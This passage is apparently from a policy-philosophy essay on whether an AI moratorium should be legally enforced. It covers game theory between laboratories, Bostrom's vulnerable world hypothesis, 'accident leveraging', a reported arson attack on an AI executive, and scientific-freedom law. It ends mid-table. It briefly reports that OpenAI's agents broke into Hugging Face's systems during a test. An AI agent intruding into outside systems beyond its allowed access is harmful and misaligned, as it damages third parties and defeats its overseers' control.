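Smith's own solution depends on how much explanation the harm would need. If the gun goes off, nobody wonders how it could have happened, because the bullet had to be in some chamber, but if a man's toaster burns down his neighbour's house, people ask about faulty wiring or a gas leak. Smith proposes that people have a right not to be exposed to harms that would need little explanation, however improbable those harms are.

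Even if campaigners didn't have to agree on a probability of extinction, the disagreement over the risk would remain. Yudkowsky thinks that building something much cleverer than people before anyone knows how to control it would ordinarily lead to extinction. A developer who trusts current safety methods thinks something would have to go wrong before extinction could happen.

Smith's test is more useful for deciding whom to coerce. A company that switches on a superintelligence might cause a catastrophe on its own, but a student who publishes a slightly better training method could contribute to one only through the later choices of many other people. Smith tentatively suggests that such outside factors reduce a person's responsibility. Premise 1 therefore supports stopping the final training run much more strongly than it supports the research restrictions in Article VIII of the draft treaty.

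According to one argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, driving is permissible because drivers exchange risks fairly. Each driver endangers the others, and they all get to travel. AI development fits this description poorly, since a few companies expose billions of people to a risk that those people cannot impose on them. The public may get better medicines and cheaper goods in return, but nobody can decline the exchange. An American who thinks it a bad bargain can at least vote for a Congress that would ban superintelligence, but a Kenyan cannot. That seems a good reason for public authorities, preferably of many countries, to make the decision instead of companies, though it doesn't show that they should choose a ban.

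### Two games between laboratories

Shortly after the open letter of March 2023, Juvshik explained in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* why he expected a voluntary pause to fail. Everyone benefits if the whole industry is careful, but each company gains by carrying on while the others hold back, much as a passenger gains by riding the subway without paying. He concluded that rules for AI need to be enforced through fines, closures and, in extreme cases, criminal charges.

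Whether he is right depends on what the laboratories want. Suppose two of them, A and B, must each decide whether to pause or race. The invented numbers below show how much each laboratory values each outcome, with A's value first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If laboratory B pauses, laboratory A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Verification alone doesn't help, because a laboratory that sees its rival pause still prefers to race.

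If the state imposes a penalty *p* for racing, A gets 4 − *p* by racing alone and 2 − *p* if both laboratories race. By pausing, A gets 3 if the other laboratory pauses and 1 if it races. Pausing is therefore A's better choice in both cases if *p* is greater than 1.

The penalty *p* must be larger if laboratories can hide violations. If the state catches only one violator in four, the expected penalty is *p*/4, so *p* must exceed 4. Legislators may therefore have a reason to attach long sentences to an offence that is hard to detect, though better inspections would allow lighter ones.

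Suppose each laboratory would rather stop along with its rival than win alone, perhaps because its leaders think even the winner might die.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game. A wants to pause if B pauses and to race if B races. If A thinks that B will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Pausing is better when *q* is more than one half. Inspectors who can confirm that B has stopped are enough to make A pause, and the state does not need to punish anyone.

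Assurance that every laboratory will pause becomes harder to provide as the number of laboratories grows. Suppose laboratory A has seven rivals, each independently 90% likely to pause, and one laboratory racing would ruin the pause for everyone. The chance that all seven rivals pause is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so A races. The other laboratories may race for the same reason, even though all of them want to pause.

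Public statements don't show which game the laboratories are in. In both games, each laboratory prefers a joint pause to a joint race, so its chief executive has reason to offer to stop if everyone else does, or even to ask for a law. The games differ in what a laboratory would do once it knew that its rivals had stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would carry on. Nobody has tested this at the frontier, because the laboratories have never had a joint halt that they could verify.

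Laboratories' attitudes to inspection are weaker evidence of whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, a laboratory gains by proving that it has stopped, so it should welcome inspectors, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would rather appear to stop while continuing in secret. But a laboratory might also refuse inspectors to protect its trade secrets. Its internal plans for using a lead over competitors would be more revealing.

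The laboratories may not all face the same payoffs. A company whose leaders fear extinction may want to pause if others do, while a company whose leaders dismiss the danger wants to win. Verification would only confirm that the second company was still racing, so the first would race too. A penalty large enough to stop the unworried company would give the worried ones the assurance they need to pause. This mixed case is probably closest to reality, and it gives premise 3 its best support. However, the tables don't require the penalty to be prison, and a very large fine or the loss of a company's chips could also work.

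### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general case for stronger policing in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. People cannot see a ball's colour before they draw it, and they cannot put it back.

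Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by running an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Even if only one person in ten million would use such a bomb to destroy a city, a world of eight billion people would contain 800 of them, and police who stopped 99% would still miss eight.

Bostrom argues that states cannot currently be relied on to prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and that no world authority can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people want destruction. He hypothesizes that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless these conditions change. The main remedies would be much more effective preventive policing and much stronger global governance. In the most extreme version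 of such policing, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, software would monitor the recordings, and officers would respond to anything suspicious. Bostrom does not recommend building this system, and he warns that a tyrant could use it. But he thinks something like it might become necessary if someone invented a technology that would destroy civilization by default.

Superintelligence doesn't yet resemble the easy bomb, because trying to build it takes thousands of specialised chips. The hypothesis therefore supports monitoring data centres now, and would support monitoring people if better methods made it possible to build superintelligence with a few ordinary machines. Supporters of a moratorium can reasonably argue that this is a reason to act early, while inspecting buildings is still enough. But if research continues, limits on chips only postpone the problem.

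The hypothesis also makes premise 5 harder to establish. A government able to watch everyone could make itself permanent, which would be a disaster too. Someone who wants such powers to prevent extinction has to compare two catastrophes, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

### Letting harm happen to win a ban

For premise 4 to be true, governments must pass the law and then keep it in force. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call a lasting ban on research into more powerful AI a "cultural plateau", one of four ways they think humanity might survive. In the other three, scientific obstacles prevent very powerful AI, such AI has no goals that lead it to destroy humanity, or people can always detect and disable dangerous systems.

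On their model, AI destroys humanity only if all four protections fail. The chance of destruction is the product of four chances of failure, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier protections have failed. Raising the chance of a successful ban from 20% to 50% would lower its chance of failure from 80% to 50% and, if the other chances stayed the same, cut the total danger by three eighths. So a ban could be valuable even to someone who thinks it will probably fail.

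Cappelen and colleagues want protection that lasts for thousands of years, and they see serious obstacles. People disagree about the danger, governments and companies want the benefits, and each competitor fears that the others will continue. Defining what to ban would also be hard. A ban on anything more advanced than today's systems would have a fuzzy boundary, while a clearer boundary might mean banning machine learning altogether or even outlawing programming languages.

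They think an accident is one of the most likely ways to overcome these obstacles. It would have to be large enough to alarm people, clearly caused by an AI system, and hard to prevent by adjusting that system. AI agents clearly carried out the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, but a company can treat such an incident as a fault in its testing, and no government halted development because of it.

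Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Since the city survives, nobody bans further development, and by 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that people who hope for a ban should put more effort into "accident leveraging", which means using an accident to win support for a ban. Such people may also have reason to prefer laws that make companies pay after an accident over laws that require a licence beforehand, because licensing is more likely to prevent accidents. By contrast, Miotti wants governments to act before there is another warning.

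Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely to win support for a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They also point out that a dangerous system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop, so there might be no warning accident. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also not be very convincing when they complained about it.

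Their alternative is to use public anger over lost jobs. In their view, rapid automation could turn trade unions in many countries against AI research, and campaigners might even support faster automation for a while to provoke this reaction. They admit the plan is "ethically dubious" but think it less objectionable than exploiting accidents, because society normally allows employers to replace workers with machines and most people benefit in the long run.

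In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne deny that using an accident amounts to causing or allowing it. They argue that a person typically allows an accident, in the morally relevant sense, if others would ordinarily expect her to help and she knows she could have prevented it. They also doubt that angry workers would win a lasting ban. The Luddites failed to stop textile machines in England, although an old New Jersey law, inspired partly by fears of automation, still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol.

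This defence covers a campaigner who starts work after an accident has happened. It doesn't cover a safety engineer who neglects her work, since people expect her to prevent accidents. It also doesn't comfortably cover a campaigner who opposes licences because they would prevent too many accidents. The engineer and this second campaigner would both expose strangers to a risk of death without their consent, and by premise 1 a state may use force to prevent that. A person who relies on premise 1 to justify a ban cannot consistently use these methods to get one. Deliberately speeding up job losses raises a milder form of the same objection.

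### Lawful force and private violence

A bystander may use force to stop a game of Russian roulette. If AI developers are putting everyone's life at risk, the case for legal enforcement has to explain why a private citizen may not use force against them.

The question became urgent on 10 April 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that a 20-year-old Texan threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of the head of an AI company. He then allegedly went to the company's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police found him with kerosene and a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. The document also discussed "our impending extinction",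 according to Newsday (2026).

A man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt, and local prosecutors charged the man with attempted murder, Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reports. He is presumed innocent. Gunfire struck the house a few days later, according to Barr's *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026). At a July hearing in the attempted murder case, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, and new details emerged about the accused man's mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

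Yudkowsky responded later that month with an essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Some of his opponents had long claimed that his proposal for an enforced treaty was a call for violence, and the attack gave them another chance to say so. He accepts that every law ultimately rests on force, but argues that in a well-run country the state's force is predictable and avoidable. It comes from a few known sources, ordinary people can learn the rules, and anyone who obeys them can expect to be left alone. People can't avoid violence from angry strangers this way, because they can't learn what each one demands. Yudkowsky wants the only threat Altman faces to be a law against building superintelligence.

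He also argues that private attacks could not achieve their purpose, because a halt has to work everywhere. If attackers ruined one company, others would buy the chips it would have bought. If a researcher died just before making an advance, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. This is an important difference from Russian roulette, where a bystander who seizes the gun ends the danger.

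The argument from futility is convincing as things stand, but it would not rule out an attack that worked. The argument from predictability doesn't depend on whether an attack would succeed, but predictability is not enough without authority. A gangster who collects protection money every Friday is predictable, and his victims can avoid violence by paying. But he lacks authority, because nobody elected him or can vote him out, and his victims cannot appeal to a court.

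State force can also be unlawful, as when officials imprison a critic on a pretext, exempt their friends or change the rules without warning. Conversely, when Parliament fought Charles I in the 1640s, it claimed to be defending the law against a king who had broken it. Yudkowsky's defence of state force therefore holds only for force used under clear, general rules applied by independent courts. He concedes that a law can be avoidable and still be unjust. But none of this justifies someone who attacks a house at night, since he acts without public rules or courts and answers to nobody.

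Limits on chips and training compute are predictable, but the Sanders-Casar bill's clause on "precursor" traits and the treaty's power to restrict new methods immediately are much less predictable. Anyone who defends an enforced moratorium because lawful force is predictable should want those two provisions rewritten.

### Responsibility for the force one asks for

Does a person who signs a petition for a ban bear any responsibility if a researcher goes to prison for breaking it? Before that can happen, legislators must pass the ban, prosecutors must bring a case and a court must convict.

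In 2023, defending his article in TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw little moral difference between threatening force and using it, and that people who propose laws should be honest about the force involved. The first claim goes a little too far, since nobody goes to prison if everyone heeds the threat. But he is right that campaigners cannot disclaim responsibility for the ordinary results of a law they asked for.

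Smith's distinction between harms that need a special explanation and harms that don't helps here too. If Congress made developing certain AI systems a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, it would hardly be surprising if a court one day imprisoned someone whose work was harmless. Officials would share the blame, but they would be doing roughly what the campaigners had asked. Each campaigner's share might be tiny, and it would not make her support for the law wrong, just as it isn't wrong to support laws against murder knowing that courts sometimes convict the innocent. People who succeed in blocking a ban likewise take on some responsibility for the risk that continues.

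Campaigners are much less responsible when a stranger commits a crime against their express wishes. PauseAI, a campaign group, said that the man accused of attacking Altman's home had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier. None of the roughly 34 messages he posted there explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous", according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). If the chance of a violent reaction made a warning wrong, nobody could warn the public about any serious danger. Campaigners should still reject violence plainly and avoid claiming more certainty than they have.

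Supporters of a legal moratorium should say how they want it enforced. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition without mentioning penalties, so its signatories may have anything from fines to long prison terms in mind. Those who would accept fines but not prison have good reason to say so publicly, because legislators may cite their signatures in support of a bill that contains both.

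## The case for a right to do research

Someone can believe that superintelligence might be dangerous and still object to punishing people for studying it. On this view, the state should leave research alone, as it should speech and worship, even when officials expect bad results. Some people who hold this view allow no exceptions, but more of them allow a few and require the government to prove that one applies.

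Bayertz (2006) observed in *Three Arguments For Scientific Freedom* that people usually take the principle of scientific freedom for granted and have seldom tried to justify it systematically. The choice of justification matters because an argument based on the researcher's autonomy protects different activities than one based on the growth of knowledge or the health of democracy.

### Autonomy, knowledge and democracy

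The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte thought that nobody could be an independent being without the freedom to think and seek knowledge. He inferred a human right to investigate anything, without limit. Torsten Wilholt (2012), a philosopher of science, explains why knowledge might deserve this special treatment. People need it to reflect on their aims as well as to pursue them, so it is not just one of the many things a free person might want.

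But Wilholt thinks this argument gives little support to a right for modern scientists. It is a reason not to hinder a person's own search for knowledge that matters to her freedom, whereas most scientists work in a large joint enterprise that the public pays for. Their results may help everyone to live more freely, but it doesn't follow that scientists must be free in how they find them. Similarly, nobody demands a freedom of road-building on the grounds that public roads help everyone to move about freely.

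Frontier AI companies pay for their own research, so the point about public money doesn't apply to them. The argument from autonomy still fits them badly, because a corporation has no life to reflect on and its engineers mostly work on problems that their managers choose. An amateur who trains small models at home out of curiosity has a much better claim, but even she would lose only part of one subject under a ban on large training runs. Emerick (2021) argued in *The Limits of the Rights to Free Thought and Expression* that silencing a person entirely diminishes her as a person, but such a ban would be far less restrictive.

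The second argument concerns knowledge. Mill gave four reasons for free discussion in *On Liberty*. An opinion that the authorities suppress may be true. If it is mostly false, it may still contain some truth that everyone else has missed. Even a true opinion turns into a prejudice when nobody may challenge it, and people eventually forget what it means.

Wilholt applies a similar idea to science. Nobody knows in advance which approach to a problem will succeed, so a community benefits from letting researchers try many, including unorthodox ones. Suppose each of ten possible methods has an independent 10% chance of working. If officials choose one method for everybody, the chance of success is 10%. If ten teams each try a different method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

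The same arithmetic applies to dangerous discoveries. If each of the ten methods had a one-in-ten chance of producing one, free inquiry would also raise the chance of a dangerous discovery from 10% to 65%.

Wilholt also points out limits to this argument. It supports freedom for individual researchers and groups, but not the independence of science as a whole from outside interference. It supports the freedom to choose methods more strongly than the freedom to choose questions, since industrial laboratories have produced many new ideas on topics set by others. And it gives a society reason to value this freedom only as much as it values the knowledge that results.

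A law against building superintelligence mainly forbids a goal, and researchers could still choose their own methods for other goals. Article VIII of the draft treaty would restrict new training methods themselves, and the argument from knowledge is strongest against that kind of restriction. So a defender of free inquiry could consistently accept a ban on superintelligence and reject Article VIII.

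The argument from democracy has had more political influence than the argument from knowledge. In revolutionary France in 1792, the mathematician Condorcet advised that no public authority should be able to prevent the discovery of new truths or the teaching of theories that went against its policies or interests. The historian Friedrich Dahlmann, whose proposal put the freedom of science into a German draft constitution in 1848, thought science had to keep its power to be inconvenient to governments.

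Citizens need scientific knowledge to work out which policies serve their interests and values. A government that can steer the research behind that knowledge can shape the opinions citizens are supposed to judge it by. Wilholt therefore wants something like a separation of powers between the government and the process for deciding what scientists study.

Halting AI research to prevent an accident is different from suppressing a study of pollution to hide its findings, but the halt would still rest on claims about AI that only further research can test. If only officials and their chosen experts may do that research, voters have to take the government's word that the halt is still necessary. But Wilholt's argument also counts against private actors powerful enough to steer what the public learns. Today a few companies know far more about the most capable AI systems than any voter or legislator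 does.

None of these arguments makes the freedom to do research absolute. Wilholt (2010) concluded in *Scientific freedom* that appealing to this freedom should start a public debate about the ends and means of science, and never end one.

### The right in law

Several legal texts make scientific freedom a right. *Article 13*, from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, collects the European ones. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, applies more widely.

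| Provision | What it says | Whom it binds | Limits it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant, Article 15(3) | States must "respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research" | States that have ratified it, including China; the United States has signed but not ratified | Limits set by law, for the general welfare in a democratic society, and compatible with the nature of the right |
| EU Charter, Article 13 | Scientific research "shall be free of constraint" | EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law | Respect for human dignity, and the limits that the European Convention on Human Rights allows on expression, such as public safety |
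| German Basic Law, Article 5(3) | "research and teaching shall be free" | German public authorities | None written for research, but other constitutional values can outweigh it; teachers must stay loyal to the constitution |

*General comment No. 25* (2020) explains the Covenant's provisions on science. It was written by the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the UN experts who oversee the Covenant. The Committee thinks researchers should be free to choose their aims and methods, to work with colleagues abroad and, in principle, to publish. Any restriction a state places on this freedom must be proportionate, which means that it serves a legitimate aim and can achieve it, that no milder measure could do so, and that its burdens don't outweigh its benefits.

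The committee treats restrictions on the process of research more leniently than restrictions on its content. A state may regulate the process, for example to protect people who take part in experiments, but it faces a "strict burden of justification" for any restriction on content. A ceiling on training compute is probably a restriction on process, while a ban on studying more efficient training methods is plainly a restriction on content. The committee also noted that the precautionary principle, which permits action against a grave danger before anyone has proved it, is more controversial when applied to research than to the use of its results.

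The general comment does not bind states. Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann pointed out in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that its effect depends on whether states accept it as a legitimate reading of the Covenant. An American court would have little reason to follow it, since the United States never ratified the Covenant.

In Germany the right to do research protects against more than outright bans. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin lists requiring special permission for a research project among the restrictions that need a constitutional justification. A German law that required licences for AI experiments would also need such a justification, unless the courts decided that the work was not science.

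Such a justification can succeed even when scientists disagree about the danger. The state government of Saxony-Anhalt challenged German rules on genetically modified crops, partly because it thought they would discourage universities from running field trials. Anyone releasing modified organisms had to notify a federal register at least three working days in advance, and could owe compensation if the crops contaminated a neighbour's harvest. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the rules in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010* (2010).

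The judges reasoned that the long-term effects of genetic engineering were still unsettled and that releasing modified organisms might be irreversible. In their view, this gave legislators a "particular duty of care" rather than a reason to wait, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010). They also found the Act's burdens reasonable for people acting "for the purpose of research".

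Supporters of AI regulation can fairly cite this case, since a superintelligence that escaped human control might also be impossible to recall. But the rules kept the trials legal, and they applied to organisms in open fields next to other people's farms. The judgment supports registers, permits and liability for experiments that can affect outsiders, but it is a much weaker argument for imprisoning people for work inside a laboratory.

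### Where inquiry becomes conduct

Thinking about a dangerous subject puts nobody else at risk, but publishing might, because readers can act on what they learn. Yet publishing is part of science under the definition the UN committee uses, which includes sharing findings and having other experts review them. A scientist who must keep her results to herself therefore cannot finish her work.

A published idea normally hurts someone only if a reader decides to act on it, and the state can punish that reader. Mill thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish a man for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The mob is so close to violence that the speaker is helping to cause it.

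Some knowledge is dangerous even in the hands of one person. In *Unacceptable Images*, the first chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, Kitcher imagines research showing that a certain mixture of broccoli, bananas and bluefish would explode with more force than the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He thinks that even the firmest believers in free science might agree not to pursue it. Publishing the recipe would let anyone with a kitchen make the weapon. American courts have ruled on real disputes of this kind, over bomb designs and encryption software.

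A state also has to control ideas differently from equipment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* explains that a state can stop people riding motorbikes by destroying the bikes and banning imports, but it cannot make speech impossible and can only punish the speaker afterwards. Even censors who demand to see a manuscript first rely on the threat of punishment. So a government could prevent most large training runs by controlling chips, but it could suppress a training method only by threatening the people who know it.

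Teaching resembles publishing, except that a good teacher also passes on skills that are hard to learn from a paper. Her students still decide how to use those skills. We don't blame a flying instructor if a pupil later crashes a plane on purpose, unless the instructor knew of the plan.

Experiments are different because they can hurt people directly. Nearly everyone who defends free inquiry accepts that it doesn't entitle scientists to use people without their consent, as Nazi doctors did with prisoners and as researchers did in the Tuskegee syphilis study when they withheld treatment from patients. But most experiments, such as training a small model on a laptop, endanger no outsiders and deserve almost as much protection as the thinking behind them.

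Kitcher shows why we cannot divide protected science from unprotected technology by the researcher's aims. He imagines a line of people who work on cloning, from an embryologist who only wants to understand cells to a breeder who only wants better pigs. Each person cares slightly more about pigs than the last, so there is no obvious place to draw a boundary. Many AI researchers would stand somewhere in the middle, since they want both to understand learning and to sell a product.

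A better test is whether the act could seriously harm people who haven't agreed to the risk, even if nobody else chooses to misuse it. If so, the state may regulate it as conduct, even though it may also be inquiry. A field trial of a modified crop is inquiry, for example, but it can also contaminate neighbouring land, and the scientist's curiosity is no reason for the neighbours to accept that.

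Building a system is the step most likely to meet this test, because the system can keep acting after the experiment ends. A developer might reply that training a model is a form of speech. In *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Étienne Brown argues that teaching a chatbot to send suicidal users to professional help is at least as expressive as setting the rules of a social media site. But he adds that, on the standard account, conduct is expressive only if it is meant to convey a message that an audience would recognise. Training a model to be better at programming does not meet that standard, because it conveys no message.

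Brown thinks users have a stronger claim, because freedom of expression includes a right to receive information. However, that right might require the government either to leave chatbots alone or to make rules that keep the public well informed. The right also protects people's access to a finished model much more clearly than a company's wish to train the next one.

### A theorist's paper and a company's training run

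Suppose a theorist discovers a way to train models with half the compute and wants to publish it. Her paper could contribute to a catastrophe only through other people's later choices, and a state can still inspect their chips and stop a dangerous training run.

Her paper would make the inspectors' job harder, though. If her discovery came on top of the threefold yearly fall in compute that the draft treaty assumes, the compute needed for a forbidden capability would drop below the monitored range about seven and a half months (ln 2 / ln 3 years) earlier. That is a real harm, but hardly comparable to that of publishing Kitcher's recipe.

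Supporters of research controls are more worried about the combined effect of many such papers. Twenty papers that each cut the compute needed by 5% would together cut it by 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, which is nearly a year of the trend. A law aimed at that combined effect would have to cover nearly everyone who improves training methods, even though each author contributes little. Under the UN committee's test, a government would have to show that chip controls could not maintain the halt without such a law. It could probably show this only for a halt much longer than two or three years.

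A company's large training run is an experiment, and the UN committee accepts that private companies do genuine research. But the run also produces a system that may be able to act on the outside world, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. If the evidence shows that a larger model could do far worse, the company is exposing outsiders to a risk they haven't accepted. Calling the run research would not exempt it from regulation, just as it did not exempt the field trials in Germany. The state would still have to show that a ban was proportionate and that permits or better containment would not be enough.

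The argument from knowledge doesn't help the company much either. It usually keeps its best methods secret, so other scientists can't check, correct or build on them. The UN committee considers secrecy "in principle contrary to the integrity of science". Secrecy is no reason to ban the company's work, since other businesses, such as restaurants, also keep their methods secret. But a company that shares little with other scientists can't claim protection for the sake of shared knowledge. Its products may still benefit the public, but that is a separate argument about benefits and harms.

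A university that published its code, data and finished model would have a better claim to a right to do research, because that openness makes the project good science. But publishing the model also lets anyone copy it and remove its safeguards, which increases the threat if the model is dangerous.

A ban on teaching and publishing is much harder to reconcile with scientific freedom. It would stop people from learning a subject and correcting one another's mistakes, even if they never used a large computing cluster. The UN committee presumes that states may not put up barriers to education and information on science. Such a ban would also make its own justification harder to challenge. Researchers who found that the danger was smaller than legislators had thought might be unable to explain why without describing forbidden methods. The belief that AI is too dangerous to study could then become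 the kind of prejudice that Mill described.

### Kitcher on research that harms

Kitcher doubts that Mill's arguments protect all scientific research. On his reading, Mill wanted free discussion mainly so that people could work out how to live. He thinks research sometimes makes this harder for people who already have the fewest chances to do it, and that in such cases Mill's own principles count against the research.

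Kitcher considers studies of whether women or members of racial minorities are naturally less suited to certain jobs. The evidence on such questions is usually unclear, but many people still half believe in the inequality, so they treat unclear evidence as near proof of it. The group then loses respect and public support. If the evidence favours equality, almost nothing improves, because equality is already the official view. On balance, the research can be expected to harm the group. Kitcher concludes that scientists ought not to do it, and that nobody has a right to free inquiry when it unfairly burdens people who are already worse off.

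Yet he calls the demand for a ban a "further, illegitimate, step". A ban would lead people to suspect that officials were hiding an unpleasant truth, and the researchers could present themselves as heirs of Galileo, so the prejudice would grow. He suspects that withdrawing public money would backfire in the same way. He doesn't expect scientists to restrain themselves either, because those drawn to the subject are the least likely to accept his argument.

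*Two Millian Arguments*, a reply that draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, suggests that scientists can deal with the problem through open criticism. If they expose the faulty assumptions behind the research, they can reject its claims without limiting anyone's speech. Kitcher would presumably answer that the public often hears the claim long before the correction.

His objection to a ban doesn't apply easily to AI. The research he discusses does harm through the beliefs it encourages, and a ban would strengthen those beliefs. A dangerous AI system would do harm through its actions, whatever people believed about it, and open criticism couldn't disable an escaped model the way it can refute a bad theory of race. So his reasons are weak against a legal limit on training runs. They are stronger against a ban on publishing papers, which would make the forbidden methods look powerful and make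 martyrs of the people who published them.

His case for refraining from research is also hard to apply to AI. He assumes that the research doesn't really benefit the people it threatens, but AI research may give those it threatens better medicines. He would also abandon a line of research only when it is clearly harmful, and experts still dispute whether AI research is. But his pessimism about self-restraint seems to apply very well. The people who build frontier AI are mostly those who think they can do so safely, so moral appeals will tend to persuade the ones who were already cautious.

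### Libertarian critics

Some critics think proposals to control AI treat ordinary freedom as a hazard. *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, published in From the New World, replies to a 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI. Its writer, Brian, rewords the three problems that the paper gives as reasons for regulation. The first is that models have unexpected capabilities, which he takes to mean that people can easily innovate with them. The second is that developers struggle to keep a released model safe, which he takes to mean that others can easily build on it. The third is that models spread, which he takes to mean that people are using their constitutional right to share them. He gives the plan some credit for targeting AI and hardware companies rather than ordinary users.

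The rewording is a useful reminder that a rule against unexpected uses also forbids inventions nobody planned. But it doesn't settle the question, because the same feature can be both a freedom and a danger. For example, the spread of a lethal virus sample could be described as scientists using their right to share.

Brian's stronger objection is that the paper supports the benefits of AI with real examples but the harms only with imagined ones. AI agents have since broken into real companies' systems, which weakens the objection. It still applies to extinction, for which all the evidence is indirect.

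*Against an AI Research Moratorium*, an online response to the proposal for a six-month pause, starts from rivalry rather than rights. Each group that wants power can join a moratorium, openly refuse, or claim to join and carry on in secret. The writer expects the groups that carry on in secret to win, leaving the most secretive and paranoid organisations in control of the most powerful AI, without the public knowing. The writer thinks a body with a monopoly on AI would be no safer, because it would soon serve its own interests and would have a perfect excuse to control speech. The essay instead proposes "freedom and transparency", under which nobody would control AI development and every developer would have to publish its code and training data.

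Readers replied that a careless rival could copy a design as soon as a careful laboratory published it, which would leave less time to make new systems safe. They also doubted that anyone could easily run a large project in secret, because it would need many employees who keep quiet and many chips that nobody traces.

The essay's writer accepts limits on the right to do research and would treat attempts to conceal AI development as a crime, "an act of aggression against humanity in the future". Such a law would fit the argument from shared knowledge far better than a ban on publishing would. But it would still coerce researchers, and officials could not find a hidden training run without chip records and inspections like those proposed in the draft treaty.

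## The case that a halt would cost more than it saves

Someone who thinks researchers have no special rights can still oppose a moratorium because of its likely results. A halt would delay any good that superintelligence might do, and some opponents think it would also make a catastrophe more likely. These opponents reject the premise, which the case for enforcement needs, that a ban would do less harm than it prevents.

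Many opponents of a halt are thinking of AI's benefits to medicine. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) wants faster development mainly because he expects it to bring billions of living people better treatments, more wealth and a wider choice of products. Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed argument of this kind, although campaigners can cite his vulnerable world hypothesis in favor of a moratorium.

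### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill her at once, but without it she will probably die within months, and if it succeeds she gains many healthy years. She might sensibly wait for a better surgeon, though not for too long. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics of AI companies often use, because a player who puts down the revolver is safe, but people would keep dying if AI development stopped. About 170,000 die every day from disease, ageing and other causes.

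Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He assumes that these people have 40 years left on average and that a failed launch of superintelligence would kill them all immediately. He assumes that a successful launch would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

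In the simplest version, humanity either launches superintelligence now or never does. If the chance of catastrophe is *x*, launching gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years of life, and never launching gives 40. Launching therefore gives more years on average whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This figure depends heavily on the assumption of 1,400 years. If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The calculation also gives a year added to a very long life the same value as a year added to a short one. Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and he allows for this in later versions of the calculation.

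### Waiting for a better surgeon

Humanity could also launch later, after more safety work. In his next model, Bostrom assumes that this work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining danger each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate.

Let *P* be the chance of catastrophe at a given moment and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Waiting another year lowers the danger by about *rP*. It costs about *m*₀(1 − *P*), since a fraction *m*₀ of people die during the year, and they would have survived only if the launch had succeeded. People also get to live that year in the ordinary way, which is worth *m*₁ if a 1,400-year life counts as 1. Gains and costs balance when

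*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

It is better to wait until the danger falls below this level and then launch. The waiting times in the table are Bostrom's, and the last column comes from the formula.

| Danger removed each year | Starting danger 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | Danger left at launch, if waiting was worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
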